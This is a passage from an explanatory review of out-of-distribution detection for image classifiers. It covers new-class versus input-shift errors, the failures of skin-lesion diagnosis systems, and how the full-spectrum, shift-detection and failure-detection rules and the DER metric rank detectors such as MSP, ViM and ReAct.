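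Pretraining raised MSP's AUROC by 27.6 points on new dog breeds but by only 2.1 on new dishes. Some of the "new" breeds are also ImageNet classes, so the network had already been pretrained on them. Techapanurak and Okatani removed the dishes that are ImageNet classes but deliberately kept the overlapping breeds, because such overlap could occur in practice. The dog dataset is also smaller, which would make pretraining more useful even without the overlap. The dish results are therefore a safer guide to how well these detectors find classes the network was never trained on, even in pretraining.

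The accuracy estimates were also less precise on a real change of camera. For a classifier of office objects trained on pictures from Amazon, MSP's estimates for webcam and camera photographs were off by 10.6 points on average, and the cosine detector's by 8.5. Techapanurak and Okatani had trained the estimators on artificial corruptions, which may not resemble a change of camera. Each batch had only 50 images, so chance would produce some of the error. An alarm based on such estimates could detect a collapse in accuracy but would probably miss a drop of five points.

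### Two failures in skin diagnosis

A 2019 competition in diagnosing skin lesions directly measured the danger from new classes. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that teams received 25,331 training images in eight diagnostic categories. The test set also included conditions outside those eight, which the teams' programs were supposed to put in a ninth category, "not trained". The 25 best programs called 47.1% of the images of these conditions malignant. In a comparison with 18 dermatologists, the programs recognised 6% of the untrained conditions as such, while the dermatologists recognised 26%.

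Combalia and colleagues warn that errors like these would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. Later researchers can easily miss the problem, because they can drop the ninth category and still test on the other eight. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, for example, leaves out all 2,047 images of unknown conditions, about a quarter of the test set, because its system covers only the eight diagnoses.

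In the competition, the median program's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across categories) was 68% on images from a hospital in Vienna and 42% on images from one in Barcelona. Excluding conditions absent from the training data raised the Barcelona figure to 49%, so new classes explain only 7 of the 26 points. The other 19 are not a clean measure of input-space shift, because both hospitals also supplied training images and the Barcelona set was deliberately closer to clinical practice.

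Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, give a better example of input-space shift. They built classifiers that distinguished melanomas from ordinary moles about as well as dermatologists did, and calibrated them on validation images. On unselected photographs from a remote-diagnosis service for US veterans, one representative classifier was right 77.2% of the time, although its confidence implied 90.7%. The service had several photographs of each of 79 lesions, taken in the same setting, and for 24 of these lesions the classifier's decision depended on which photograph was used. Rotating a photograph or changing its brightness could also reverse a diagnosis.

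The same classifier had trouble with new classes. Young and colleagues showed it two kinds of keratosis (a rough or scaly growth) that were absent from its training data. Its confidence on these was lower than on moles but similar to its confidence on melanomas. A confidence threshold high enough to reject most of the keratoses would therefore also reject many melanomas. Another set of models, trained to reject difficult cases, rejected keratoses no more often than melanomas.

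### Different remedies

When an image is label-shifted, the classifier should first refuse to label it and, where the stakes justify it, pass it to a person. The developers of the dog app then have no reason to keep the sofa, but the developers of the insect system should save the unfamiliar insect, have an expert name it, and add the species to the list once they have enough examples. In the stream of 10,000 images, perfect refusal would prevent the 200 errors but leave those images unclassified. Adding all the new classes and recognising them with 80% accuracy would turn 160 of the errors into right answers.

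For input-shifted images, the best remedy is usually to improve the classifier's accuracy through robust training such as AugMix. If this raised accuracy on the 2,000 corrupted images from 50% to 60%, it would remove 200 errors, as many as a perfect new-class detector would, without refusing any images. It would not help with the 200 new-class images.

When the shift appears only after deployment, developers can retrain the classifier on labelled images from the new setting or adapt it using unlabelled ones. Young and colleagues also recommend calibrating a medical classifier on a sample of the patients it will serve. Their classifier was calibrated on validation images but was not well calibrated in the clinics. Averaging its predictions over rotated and brightened copies of each image did not make it better at separating melanomas from moles.

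Monitoring can show when such work is needed, because a failing camera affects many images at once. Suppose average confidence is 85% on ordinary images and 60% on both corrupted and new-class images. The 2,000 corrupted images lower the stream's average by 5 points, which is easy to notice. The 200 new-class images lower it by half a point, which a monitor could miss, so the system has to judge each image separately.

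Some input shifts also need a check on each image. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied skin photographs in which a doctor had drawn on the skin in ink or placed a colour chart beside the lesion. The scanner, hospital and patient records can all look normal for such a picture, so the mark can be detected only from the image itself. Checking for low confidence may miss it, since Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which predictions on images with marks and other artefacts were as confident as those on clean images.

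## How should a detector be scored when both shifts are present?

In new-class detection, a detector should accept every image of a known class. Taken literally, this includes a pencil sketch of a triceratops that the classifier mistakes for a wallet. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept such an image, and they score detectors by three different rules:

- **Full-spectrum evaluation:** accept every image of a known class, including all input-shifted ones.
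- **Shift detection:** accept ordinary photographs of known classes and reject all input-shifted images.
- **Failure detection:** accept an image only if the classifier gets it right.

Under all three, the detector should reject every image of a new class.

### One detector, three scores

Suppose a detector gives six images the scores below. The renditions are drawings of known classes, like those in ImageNet-R.

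| Score | Image | Full-spectrum evaluation | Shift detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | ordinary photograph, classified correctly | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.70 | rendition, classified correctly | accept | reject | accept |
| 0.65 | new class | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.50 | rendition, misclassified | accept | reject | reject |
| 0.45 | ordinary photograph, misclassified | accept | accept | reject |
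| 0.40 | new class | reject | reject | reject |
| | AUROC | 75% | 62.5% | 100% |

Each rule gives eight pairs, each with one image to accept and one to reject. In full-spectrum evaluation, the images at 0.95 and 0.70 score higher than both new-class images, while those at 0.50 and 0.45 score higher than only one, so 6 of the 8 pairs are correctly ordered. In shift detection, the photograph at 0.95 scores higher than all four images to reject and the one at 0.45 scores higher than only one, so 5 of the 8 are. In failure detection, both images to accept score higher than all four images to reject, so all 8 are.

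The detector is therefore perfect or not much better than guessing, depending on the rule. This isn't a quirk of these particular scores. Suppose three other detectors each follow one of the rules perfectly, giving a score of 1 to the images they should accept and 0 to the rest. On the same six images, with ties counted as half, their AUROCs are:

| Detector that perfectly separates | Full-spectrum evaluation | Shift detection | Failure detection |
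|---|---|---|---|
| known classes from new ones | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| ordinary photographs from everything else | 75% | 100% | 62.5% |
| right answers from wrong ones | 75% | 62.5% | 100% |

No detector can get 100% in all three columns, because the rules require opposite decisions about the same images. A low score can mean that a detector is bad or that its designers built it for a different task.

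### Accepting every known class

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two arguments for full-spectrum evaluation. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a dog unknown because the picture looked unusual. Also, if a system refuses to answer whenever its detector rejects an image, rejecting shifted images wastes the classifier's ability to cope with them. Full-spectrum evaluation is also practical because the right decision depends only on what the image shows, so every classifier faces the same test. The images that a good detector rejects are ones whose classes the developers may want to add.

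The full-spectrum test for ImageNet extends an ordinary test of new-class detection, in which the detector should accept 45,000 validation photographs. It adds 50,000 input-shifted images that the detector should also accept: all 30,000 in ImageNet-R, all 10,000 in ImageNetV2, and 10,000 drawn evenly from the 75 versions of ImageNet-C. The detector should still reject the images in OpenOOD's two near sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO, and its three far sets.

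Adding the shifted images lowered most detectors' AUROC on the near sets by more than 10 points. The AUROC is an average over the images a detector should accept, so the published figures are enough to calculate its AUROC on the shifted images alone. Of the images to accept, 47.4% are ordinary photographs and 52.6% are shifted. MSP scored 76.0% on the ordinary photographs and 60.8% on the whole set, so it must have scored about 47.1% on the shifted images, since 0.474 × 76.0 + 0.526 × 47.1 = 60.8. The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for each detector.

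| Detector, near sets | Ordinary photographs | Full spectrum | Shifted images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47.1% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 49.9% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 53.5% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60.2% |

SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. GradNorm measures how far the output probabilities are from uniform over the classes, and its score is the size of that measure's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. All four detectors used a ResNet-50, but MOS needs its own training, and its classifier was less accurate (72.8% on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.2%).

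MSP's AUROC of 47.1% is slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Given one image of a known class in an unfamiliar form and one of a new class from the near sets, MSP is more likely to score the new class higher. MOS has the lowest AUROC of the four on ordinary photographs but the highest on the full spectrum. This may be because MOS sorts classes into broad groups, so a cartoon dog that matches no breed well can still fit the animal group.

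Training on distorted images also helped on the near sets. AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result Zhang and colleagues report on those sets, but raised MSP's by only 2.4 points. Training on distorted images gave no clear improvement on the far sets.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current detectors are sensitive to changes in appearance and are likely to flag shifted images of known classes. But a detector that is good at rejecting the classifier's mistakes would also lose AUROC in this test. The ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.2% of the ordinary photographs, but only 54.4% of all 95,000 images of known classes, which the detector is supposed to accept. A perfect full-spectrum detector would therefore accept about 43,000 images that the classifier gets wrong.

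Consider a detector that gives 1 to every image the classifier gets right and 0 to every other image. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy on the images to accept, the detector's AUROC in new-class detection is

a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

because the correctly classified images beat every new-class image and the misclassified ones tie with them. This gives 88.1% on the ordinary photographs and 77.2% on the full spectrum. A perfect failure detector would thus lose 10.9 points, not far from the 15.2 that MSP loses on the near sets. A drop of around ten points is a fault only if the detector ought to accept images that the classifier will get wrong.

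### Rejecting every input-shifted image

The case for shift detection is that developers don't know how well a classifier works outside the conditions in which they tested it. If they measured its accuracy only on ordinary photographs, they don't know its accuracy on sketches, so the cautious choice is to refuse sketches until someone tests them. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, name three earlier papers that follow this rule, including the one that introduced the Generalized ODIN detector. Researchers still use the rule, and both Gabetni and colleagues and Karmacharya and colleagues worked on detecting input-space shift in 2026.

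A system that monitors a camera or a scanner may need this, since it is meant to detect change. Using it to decide whether to accept individual answers is wasteful, and more so when the classifier is good. Averly and Chao tested MSP as a shift detector on a standard ResNet-50 and several versions of CLIP, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R images accepted | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-Sketch images accepted |
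|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% | 24.1% | 65.7% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| CLIP with a large transformer (ViT-L/14) | 87.7% | 96.1% | 59.6% | 87.4% |

In shift detection, accepting any image in this table counts as an error, so MSP looks worst with the most accurate classifier. But the large transformer classifies 87.7% of ImageNet-R correctly, and a perfect shift detector would reject all of those correct answers. Accepting everything is not a good policy either, at least with the ordinary ResNet-50, because 63.8% of its answers on ImageNet-R would be wrong.

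The rule also needs a boundary between ordinary and shifted images, and input-space shift has no natural one. ImageNetV2 differs only slightly from ImageNet, and with the ResNet-50, MSP accepted about 94% of its images, almost the same share as for ImageNet. Anyone applying the rule has to decide whether this is a failure to detect a shift or a sensible response to ordinary photographs.

### Accepting only what the classifier gets right

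Zhu and colleagues, and Averly and Chao, propose using failure detection to resolve this disagreement. They argue that a detector is meant to stop a system from giving unreliable answers, so it should accept a slightly noisy photograph that the classifier labels correctly and reject a clean one that the classifier mislabels.

Averly and Chao point out that this rule includes the other two as special cases. If a classifier gets every image of a known class right, failure detection is the same as full-spectrum evaluation. If it gets every ordinary photograph right and every shifted image wrong, failure detection is the same as shift detection. Real classifiers get some shifted images right and others wrong, so whether a detector should accept a particular sketch depends on the classifier.

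Which images a detector should reject therefore depends on the classifier. Averly and Chao left out a detector called ReAct for this reason. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, which can change the classifier's predictions as well as the detector's scores, so they could not have compared it with the other detectors on exactly the same set of correct and incorrect predictions.

Lucky guesses are also a problem. A photograph blurred beyond recognition keeps its original label, and if the classifier happens to predict that label, the detector is supposed to accept the image. This would be rare with 1,000 classes, but a classifier that only distinguishes melanomas from moles would guess correctly about half the time if the two were equally common. A dermatologist would ask for another photograph, so the detector would be right to reject this one, but it would lose points for doing so when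 the guess was right.

The same applies when the classifier is right for a bad reason. If doctors mostly draw ink marks beside suspicious lesions, a classifier could learn to classify many of those images correctly from the ink alone. Shift detection may be the better rule for unusable or misleading images, even though it's the wrong one for cartoons. These images can't be identified from their labels, so a test would need people to judge whether each image contains enough evidence for an answer.

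### How the threshold changes the winner

Failure detection also differs from the traditional task in how it treats ordinary photographs, and this alone can reverse the order of two detectors. Zhu and colleagues compared MSP and GradNorm on a ResNet-50, averaging FPR95 over the four borrowed sets of new classes (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures). On the same new-class images, MSP's FPR95 was 27.54 points worse than GradNorm's when the threshold was set to accept 95% of all validation images, but 16.55 points better when it was set to accept 95% of the correctly classified ones.

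For example, suppose a classifier gets 760 of 1,000 validation photographs right and 240 wrong. A threshold that accepts 95% of all the photographs can reject only the 50 with the lowest scores. If the threshold instead has to accept 95% of the 760 right ones, it can reject up to 38 of those and any number of the 240 wrong ones.

- If a detector gives all 240 wrong answers lower scores than any right answer, the threshold can move up until it rejects the 240 and another 38, or 278 photographs in total.
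- If a detector's scores have nothing to do with whether the classifier is right, rejecting 38 right answers means rejecting about 12 wrong ones too. That is 50 in total, so the threshold stays where it was.

A higher threshold also rejects more new-class images. The change therefore helps detectors that separate correct predictions from wrong ones. MSP does this because training makes the classifier put high probability on correct labels. The system rejects more photographs of known classes too, but most of the additional ones are photographs the classifier mislabeled.

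Averly and Chao made the same comparison with five detectors on a ResNet-50 and eight sets of new classes. The stricter threshold lowered FPR95 for all five detectors, most of all for MSP. But MSP only caught up with the more advanced detectors, so the direction of the effect is better established than the size of the reversal that Zhu and colleagues found. The two teams used different sets of new classes, and Averly and Chao's included ImageNet-O, whose builders selected images with a high MSP.

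### The detection error rate

Zhu and colleagues wanted a single score for the whole task, covering mistakes on ordinary photographs, shifted images and new classes. Their detection error rate (DER) at a threshold τ is

DER(τ) = (right answers rejected + wrong answers accepted) / all images

Any answer to a new-class image counts as wrong. In the example with six images, a threshold of 0.60 accepts the two correctly classified images and one new-class image, so the DER is 1/6, or 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 also accepts both misclassified images, which raises the DER to 50%, while raising it to 0.68 reduces the DER to zero. The AUROC for failure detection stays at 100% in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

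DER95 and DER99 both set the threshold using training images that the classifier gets right. DER95 uses a threshold that 95% of those images score above, and DER99 uses one that 99% score above, so the detector is more permissive under DER99. The reason given is that a deployed system processes one image at a time and needs a threshold fixed in advance from data that is already available.

They then tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers, from older convolutional networks such as VGG to transformers. The eight test sets were the four borrowed sets of new classes, three input-shifted sets (ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2), and ImageNet's validation set. The final score is the plain average over the eight. The table below shows some of the results for ResNet-50. Its last row does not come from the paper.

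| Detector | Average DER99 | Average DER95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 31.6% | 22.1% |
| KL matching | 34.4% | 21.8% |
| ReAct | 34.8% | 20.9% |
| Energy | 39.6% | 25.0% |
| ViM | 46.7% | 29.2% |
| GradNorm | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 68.1% | 62.1% |
| Rejecting every image | about 28% | about 28% |

MSP had the lowest average DER99 on ResNet-50, VGG19 and MobileNetV2, and was close to the best on the other models. On the transformer Swin-B, for example, it was 0.14 points behind ViM. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no detector consistently beats MSP by a significant margin and that researchers may have overestimated the field's progress.

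The choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of detector. ViM accepted 98.9% of the iNaturalist plants with VGG19 and 1.0% with Swin-B, both at the DER99 threshold. More accurate classifiers usually had a lower DER, but not always, since ViM did better on a ResNet-101 than on either the smaller ResNet-50 or the larger ResNet-152. Training changed the results too. Strong adversarial training raised MSP's DER99 on a ResNet-50 by 15.3 points. Distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another network, lowered the DER of KNN by 27.0 points on a ResNet-50 and raised it by 9.0 on a transformer, DeiT-B. (KNN scores an image by its distance to the *k*-th nearest training image in the network's feature space.)

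### Problems with the average

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the DER average. A detector that rejects every image makes no mistakes on the four sets of new classes. On each of the other four sets, it makes a mistake whenever the classifier is right, so its DER equals the classifier's accuracy. A ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 76% of the validation images, 64% of ImageNetV2, 36% of ImageNet-R, and between 40% and 50% of ImageNet-C, depending on the version. The detector's average DER over all eight sets is therefore about 28%.

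At the DER99 threshold, a system that rejects every input beats all nine detectors on this classifier, even though it is useless. It wins only because half of the test sets consist entirely of new classes. At the DER95 threshold, several detectors beat it, the best by only about 7 points.

Which detector ranks first at DER95 also depends on the mix of test sets. The table below splits the averages for the top detector and MSP.

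| Detector on ResNet-50, DER95 | Four sets of new classes | Four sets of known classes |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 15.5% | 26.3% |
| MSP | 20.3% | 24.0% |

ReAct wins when there are equal numbers of both kinds of set, but MSP would win if new-class sets had less than about a third of the weight. Only 2% of the 10,000 images in the earlier stream came from new classes, and MSP had a lower DER95 than ReAct there on both ordinary and corrupted photographs. ReAct's advantage depends on new classes being as common as known ones in the benchmark.

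The DER also combines the quality of the detector with that of the classifier. On the validation set, MSP's DER99 is 18.8% with the ResNet-50 and 13.7% with Swin-B, but Swin-B makes fewer classification mistakes. A combined measure is appropriate for choosing a complete system, since users care about the final error rate, but it makes it harder to tell whether a detector itself works better with transformers. The formula also gives rejecting a right answer the same weight as accepting a wrong one, which would be a poor choice for cancer diagnosis.

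Setting the threshold on training images is also questionable. The network has already fitted those images, so it will usually be more confident about them than about new photographs of the same classes. A threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified training images may therefore accept a smaller share of correctly classified new ones. Distance-based detectors such as Mahalanobis and KNN should likewise reject too many new images, because the training images lie unusually close to the features these detectors compare against.

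With the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis accepted 93.8% of the iNaturalist plants at the stricter threshold and KNN accepted 96.2%, so the thresholds were not too strict. KNN's result is especially odd because Guglielmo and Masana report an AUROC of 86.4% for it on iNaturalist with a ResNet-50, which means it usually ranks the plants below ordinary photographs. The two teams may have prepared the features differently. Guglielmo and Masana note, for instance, that scaling features to a common length can greatly improve the Mahalanobis detector. Until someone explains the difference, the poor results for distance-based detectors are weak evidence that MSP is as good as any newer detector. The comparison with energy, ReAct and KL matching is more convincing because none of these measures the distance to training features.

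### Scoring each kind of image separately

Averly and Chao avoid most of the problems with averaging by not averaging across tasks. They set one threshold, which accepts 95% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier gets right, and report three numbers at that threshold:

1. the share of misclassified ordinary photographs that the detector accepts
2. the share of new-class images that it accepts
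3. an F1 score for separating right answers from wrong ones on the input-shifted images.

The F1 score combines precision *P* (the share of accepted images that the classifier got right) with recall *R* (the share of right answers that the detector accepts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The detectors tested were MSP, energy, ViM, GradNorm and the highest raw logit. The eight test sets for new classes were the four borrowed ones, ImageNet-O, both halves of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The test sets for input-space shift were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The classifiers included ResNets of three sizes, a vision transformer, CLIP, and a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that includes more data augmentation and longer training.

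MSP accepted the fewest misclassified ordinary photographs with every classifier. It also usually had the highest F1 on the input-shifted images. On new classes, no method was best overall. MSP did worse than other methods with the more accurate classifiers but was the best of the five with CLIP's ResNet-50.

These results explain why teams that favour failure detection rate MSP highly, while papers on new-class detection treat it as the baseline to beat. Two of the three parts of failure detection involve separating right answers from wrong ones on known classes, which MSP does well. Averly and Chao suggest combining MSP with a detector that is better at finding new classes.

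More accurate classifiers generally made all three tasks easier, with two exceptions. The ResNet-50 trained with the newer recipe was more accurate than the standard one but made both misclassified photographs and new classes harder to detect. Averly and Chao suspect that some of the recipe's techniques make networks more overconfident. The other exception was GradNorm, which did worse as classifiers became more accurate.

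One result reported as especially important is that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the higher the F1 score for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If this is true, work on robustness also makes failures easier to detect. But part of the trend comes from how F1 is calculated. A detector that accepts every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy *a*, so its F1 is 2a/(1 + a). On ImageNet-R this gives 53% for the standard ResNet-50 and 75% for CLIP's ResNet-50, a rise of 22 points that comes entirely from classifier accuracy. F1 scores from different classifiers need to be compared with this baseline before they are used to judge the detectors.

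In their experiments, misclassified renditions were easy to separate from correctly classified photographs because they usually scored much lower. The hardest decision was between correctly classified renditions, which a detector should accept, and misclassified ordinary photographs, which it should reject, because their scores overlapped. MSP separated these two groups much better than the energy score did. A full-spectrum AUROC can't measure this ability because it counts both groups as images the detector should accept.

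### Where the rankings change

Guglielmo and Masana published full-spectrum results for 22 detectors on ImageNet in 2026, including two versions of their own method, RAS. They used OpenOOD's test and a ResNet-50. Their scores for MSP and GradNorm on the near sets match those of Zhang and colleagues almost exactly, so their results add detectors but do not independently confirm the earlier results. The table compares average AUROC over the five sets of new classes, with each detector's rank among the 22 in brackets.

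| Detector | Ordinary photographs only | Full spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 89.7% (1st) | 76.3% (1st) |
| ReAct | 87.2% (2nd) | 73.6% (4th) |
| RAS | 86.6% (3rd) | 70.3% (7th) |
| GEN | 84.6% (5th) | 67.7% (14th) |
| SHE | 84.1% (8th) | 74.3% (3rd) |
| GradNorm | 83.3% (14th) | 75.2% (2nd) |
| MSP | 81.6% (18th) | 67.7% (15th) |

ASH sets most of the features to zero and enlarges the rest. GEN computes a score from several of the highest probabilities instead of just the top one. SCALE scores 90.4% on ordinary photographs alone, slightly higher than ASH, but has no full-spectrum result.

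The top-ranked detector stays the same, but GradNorm climbs twelve places and GEN drops nine. Many of the mid-ranked detectors were within a point or two of each other before the shifted images were added, so small changes were enough to reorder them. GradNorm's rise reflects a larger difference, since it lost only 8.2 points of AUROC while GEN lost 16.9.

The rise mostly disappears when detectors are ranked by FPR95. GradNorm is then 18th on ordinary photographs and 13th on the full spectrum, and GEN is sixth on both. Zhang and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round from most papers, as the share of known-class images wrongly rejected when the threshold is set to reject 95% of new-class images. Guglielmo and Masana work within OpenOOD's framework, so their FPR95 figures, including those for SCALE and ViM on SSB-Hard, probably have the same meaning. By this definition, a system that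 used GradNorm to catch 95% of new-class images would also reject about 70% of the known-class images in the full-spectrum test. ASH would reject 57%, which is still too many for most purposes.

GradNorm's second place also depends on the classifier. On ImageNet-200, a version of the test with 200 classes and a ResNet-18, GradNorm ranks eighth in average full-spectrum AUROC, behind ViM, RAS and others.

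Comparing GradNorm with MSP across all the tests on a ResNet-50 gives a different winner depending on the rule and the choice of new classes:

| Test | MSP | GradNorm | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-class detection, near sets (AUROC) | 76.0% | 73.0% | MSP |
| New-class detection, all five sets (AUROC) | 81.6% | 83.3% | GradNorm |
| Full-spectrum evaluation, near sets (AUROC) | 60.8% | 62.7% | GradNorm |
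| Full-spectrum evaluation, all five sets (AUROC) | 67.7% | 75.2% | GradNorm |
| Failure detection, eight sets (DER99, lower is better) | 31.6% | 48.4% | MSP |
| Failure detection, eight sets (DER95, lower is better) | 22.1% | 37.3% | MSP |

The validation photographs help to explain the split. Accepting all of them would give a DER of about 24%, the ResNet-50's ordinary error rate. MSP reduces this to 18.8% at the DER99 threshold, while GradNorm's DER is 25.6%, slightly worse than having no detector. Full-spectrum evaluation does not penalize GradNorm for this, because the detector is supposed to accept images of known classes whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

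## Do detectors notice new classes or changed appearance?

A detector that separates ImageNet photographs from landscapes may be reacting to class or to appearance. To find out which, Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD, which has new classes in much the same style as ImageNet, with ImageNet-R, which has known classes in a new style. A detector that gives lower scores to ImageNet-R than to ImageNet-OOD responds more to appearance than to class.

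Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors: MSP, energy, Mahalanobis, ViM, KNN, ReAct, ASH-B (a version of ASH), Max-Logit and Max-Cosine. Max-Logit uses the highest logit, and Max-Cosine compares only the direction of an image's features with the direction of each class's weights.

### Images at the same distance

Drawings might be farther from ImageNet than the photographs in ImageNet-OOD are, and any detector would then flag them more often. To account for this, Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to its nearest ImageNet image, using the features of a second ResNet-50 trained without labels on PASS, a dataset intended to replace ImageNet. Using the classifier's own features would have made the comparison circular, because several of the detectors measure distances in them.

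Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping images at similar distances, and measured how well each detector separated each subset from ordinary ImageNet photographs. As expected, more distant subsets were easier to detect. But at equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged ImageNet-R more readily than ImageNet-OOD. To measure the gap, they fitted a straight line to each set's results and compared the lines' starting AUROCs. For energy, the 95% confidence interval was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the two intervals overlapped.

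This is good evidence that the three newer detectors react to style, but it has two weaknesses. The matching relies on distances computed by the second network, which may give style less weight than the classifier does. Also, a ResNet-50 misclassifies about 64% of ImageNet-R, so a detector that was good at finding misclassified images would give many of these images low scores.

### A zoomed ostrich

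The next example avoids the second weakness because the classifier's answer stays correct. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with almost 100% confidence. The confidence fell only to 98%. The table gives the share of ImageNet-OOD images that scored lower than the ostrich.

| Detector | Before zooming | After zooming |
|---|---|---|
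| MSP | over 99% | 95.3% |
| Energy | over 99% | 83.7% |
| ViM | over 99% | 61.6% |
| ReAct | over 99% | 61.4% |

With thresholds set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, MSP and energy would still accept the zoomed ostrich, but ViM and ReAct would reject it.

One ostrich proves little, since the team could have picked it for its effect. The appendix has a broader test with the same 75% threshold, which counts how many correctly classified images each detector throws away:

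| Detector | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

Max-Logit and MSP discard almost the same share of ordinary photographs, but Max-Logit discards 17 percentage points more of the correctly classified renditions. This is stronger evidence than the distance matching, because the classifier got every image in the table right. MSP has the same fault to a lesser degree, since it discards more than half of the corrupted photographs that the classifier got right.

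### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has not been trained on any images, so no class is known or new to it. Yang and colleagues argue that a detector running on such a network should therefore score about 50% on any test set. They tested seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s, using ImageNet-OOD, ImageNet-R and the most severe blur and noise from ImageNet-C as test sets.

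The detectors scored close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD. They scored well above 50% on blurred images, so they flagged blur even though the network was untrained. They scored below 50% on noisy images, so they rated noisy photographs as more familiar than clean ones. Untrained DenseNet-121s and Wide ResNet-50s gave similar results, except that ViM did not show the problem on DenseNet. A likely reason is that random filters respond to fine detail, which blur removes and noise adds.

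The experiment shows that a detector can get a good AUROC on blurred images without having learned anything from ImageNet. It doesn't explain the results on ImageNet-R, because the untrained networks tended to score renditions as slightly more familiar than photographs, while trained networks score them as less familiar. The trained networks' lower scores for renditions must therefore come from what they learned.

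The result on ImageNet-OOD is also a check on the test set itself. Rozumnyi and colleagues object that its images did not go through ImageNet-1k's own collection process, so they may still differ from ImageNet-1k's images in appearance in ways a detector could exploit. The untrained networks' results would probably have revealed large differences in sharpness or noise, but subtler differences could remain.

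### Nine detectors on thirteen networks

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues averaged each detector's AUROC over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. In the first three columns, the detector should accept input-shifted images of known classes and reject images from ImageNet-OOD. In the last two, it should accept ordinary ImageNet photographs and reject images from a set of new classes.

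| Detector | ImageNet-R v. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch v. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C v. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet v. OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.0% | 46.4% | 55.5% | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Max-Logit | 40.4% | 41.0% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| Energy | 38.9% | 39.9% | 51.5% | 79.9% | 87.6% |
| Max-Cosine | 36.3% | 38.0% | 55.4% | 80.7% | 85.8% |
| ASH-B | 46.2% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 79.5% | 90.1% |
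| ViM | 35.9% | 31.8% | 46.4% | 79.8% | 88.9% |
| ReAct | 35.0% | 36.9% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 82.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.8% | 30.7% | 43.6% | 64.8% | 76.0% |
| KNN | 36.9% | 26.3% | 39.7% | 59.3% | 76.0% |

Given one rendition of a known class and one photograph of a new class, MSP gives the rendition the higher score 48.0% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. ViM does so 35.9% of the time, so it ranks the rendition as more out-of-distribution in almost two cases out of three. Every detector is below 50% on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and MSP has the highest percentage. Its lead varies a lot, though. ASH-B is within two points of MSP on ImageNet-R, and Max-Cosine almost equals it on ImageNet-C.

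The last two columns show that the newer detectors' advantage on new classes depends on the test set. On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B is 0.3 points worse than MSP, ViM is level with it, and the largest gain over MSP is Max-Cosine's 0.9 points.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to appearance. They looked at the images on which each newer detector disagreed most with MSP, and found that ViM tends to reject images that resemble textures and ASH-B those that contain text. Such images seem to be more common in OpenImage-O. ViM's very low FPR95 on Textures is consistent with its tendency to reject texture-like images.

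Appearance may not be the whole explanation, because OpenImage-O's classes are probably farther in meaning from the known classes, on average, than ImageNet-OOD's. Every class in ImageNet-OOD has a close relative among the known classes, but OpenImage-O doesn't require this. MSP's AUROC is almost 5 points lower on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O, so ImageNet-OOD is harder even for a detector that reacts less to style. The newer detectors might be good at finding distant classes but no better than MSP at finding close ones. Separating the two explanations would require a test set of distant classes in ImageNet's style.

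The bottom three rows of the table are also weaker evidence than the rest. ReAct was one of the best detectors on a ResNet-50 in OpenOOD's tests, but here Yang and colleagues used settings that ReAct's developers had chosen on ImageNet. A cap on feature values that works well for one network may not suit another. The poor results for Mahalanobis and KNN may again be partly due to how the team scaled the features.

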